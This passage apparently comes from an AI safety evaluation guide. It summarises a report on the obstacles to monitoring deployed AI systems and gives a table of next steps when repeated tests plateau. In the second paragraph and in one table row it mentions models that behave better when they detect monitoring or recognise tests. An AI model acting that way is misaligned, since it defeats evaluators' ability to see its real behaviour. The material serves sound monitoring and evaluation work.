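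In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected difficulties with monitoring from three workshops and 87 papers. They consider monitoring necessary because controlled tests before release can't reproduce the variety of real use. But reviewers often have no reliable correct answers to compare outputs with, or get them late. Logs may be scattered across separate parts of a system, and reading them can invade users' privacy. Companies have little incentive to share incidents, and incident databases use different criteria.

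User reports don't fill the gap, because many people ignore requests for feedback and those who respond are often dissatisfied. Evaluation awareness can distort this evidence too, since a model may behave better when it detects monitoring. Rao and colleagues list these problems but don't measure how often each one defeats monitoring. In its summary of the report, NIST (2026) lists how often to monitor and how to combine automated and human checks as open questions.

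Monitoring can give some warning before a failure. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among real requests and forecasting how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. Using real requests also makes their method less dependent on test prompts.

### What to buy next

The next purchase depends on why more tests of the same kind have stopped helping.

| Cause of the plateau | Sign | Next purchase |
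|---|---|---|
| The decision is already settled | No plausible result of the next few batches would change it | Nothing; stop testing |
| Too few independent tests | The grader and coverage hold up, and a clean batch could change the decision | More items from new templates, under a sequential plan |
| Items resemble one another | A weaker model's failures fall in a few templates | New templates by new authors, with about 13 to 25 prompts each at a cost ratio of 20 |
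| The grader misses harm | It passes outputs that people have confirmed as harmful | Human labels and a better grader |
| The test differs from real use | Sampled conversations resemble no template | Tests built from real conversations, then a small staged release if the harm is tolerable |
| The model recognises tests | Its behaviour changes when evaluators add or remove cues | More realistic tests and checks of the model's internal activity |
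| Nobody knows whether the test can detect the danger | No result from a model known to be dangerous | A positive control |
| The harm is too rare to count | Safe and unsafe models would both almost certainly pass | Elicitation probabilities or amplification, plus a second kind of argument and safeguards that limit the damage |
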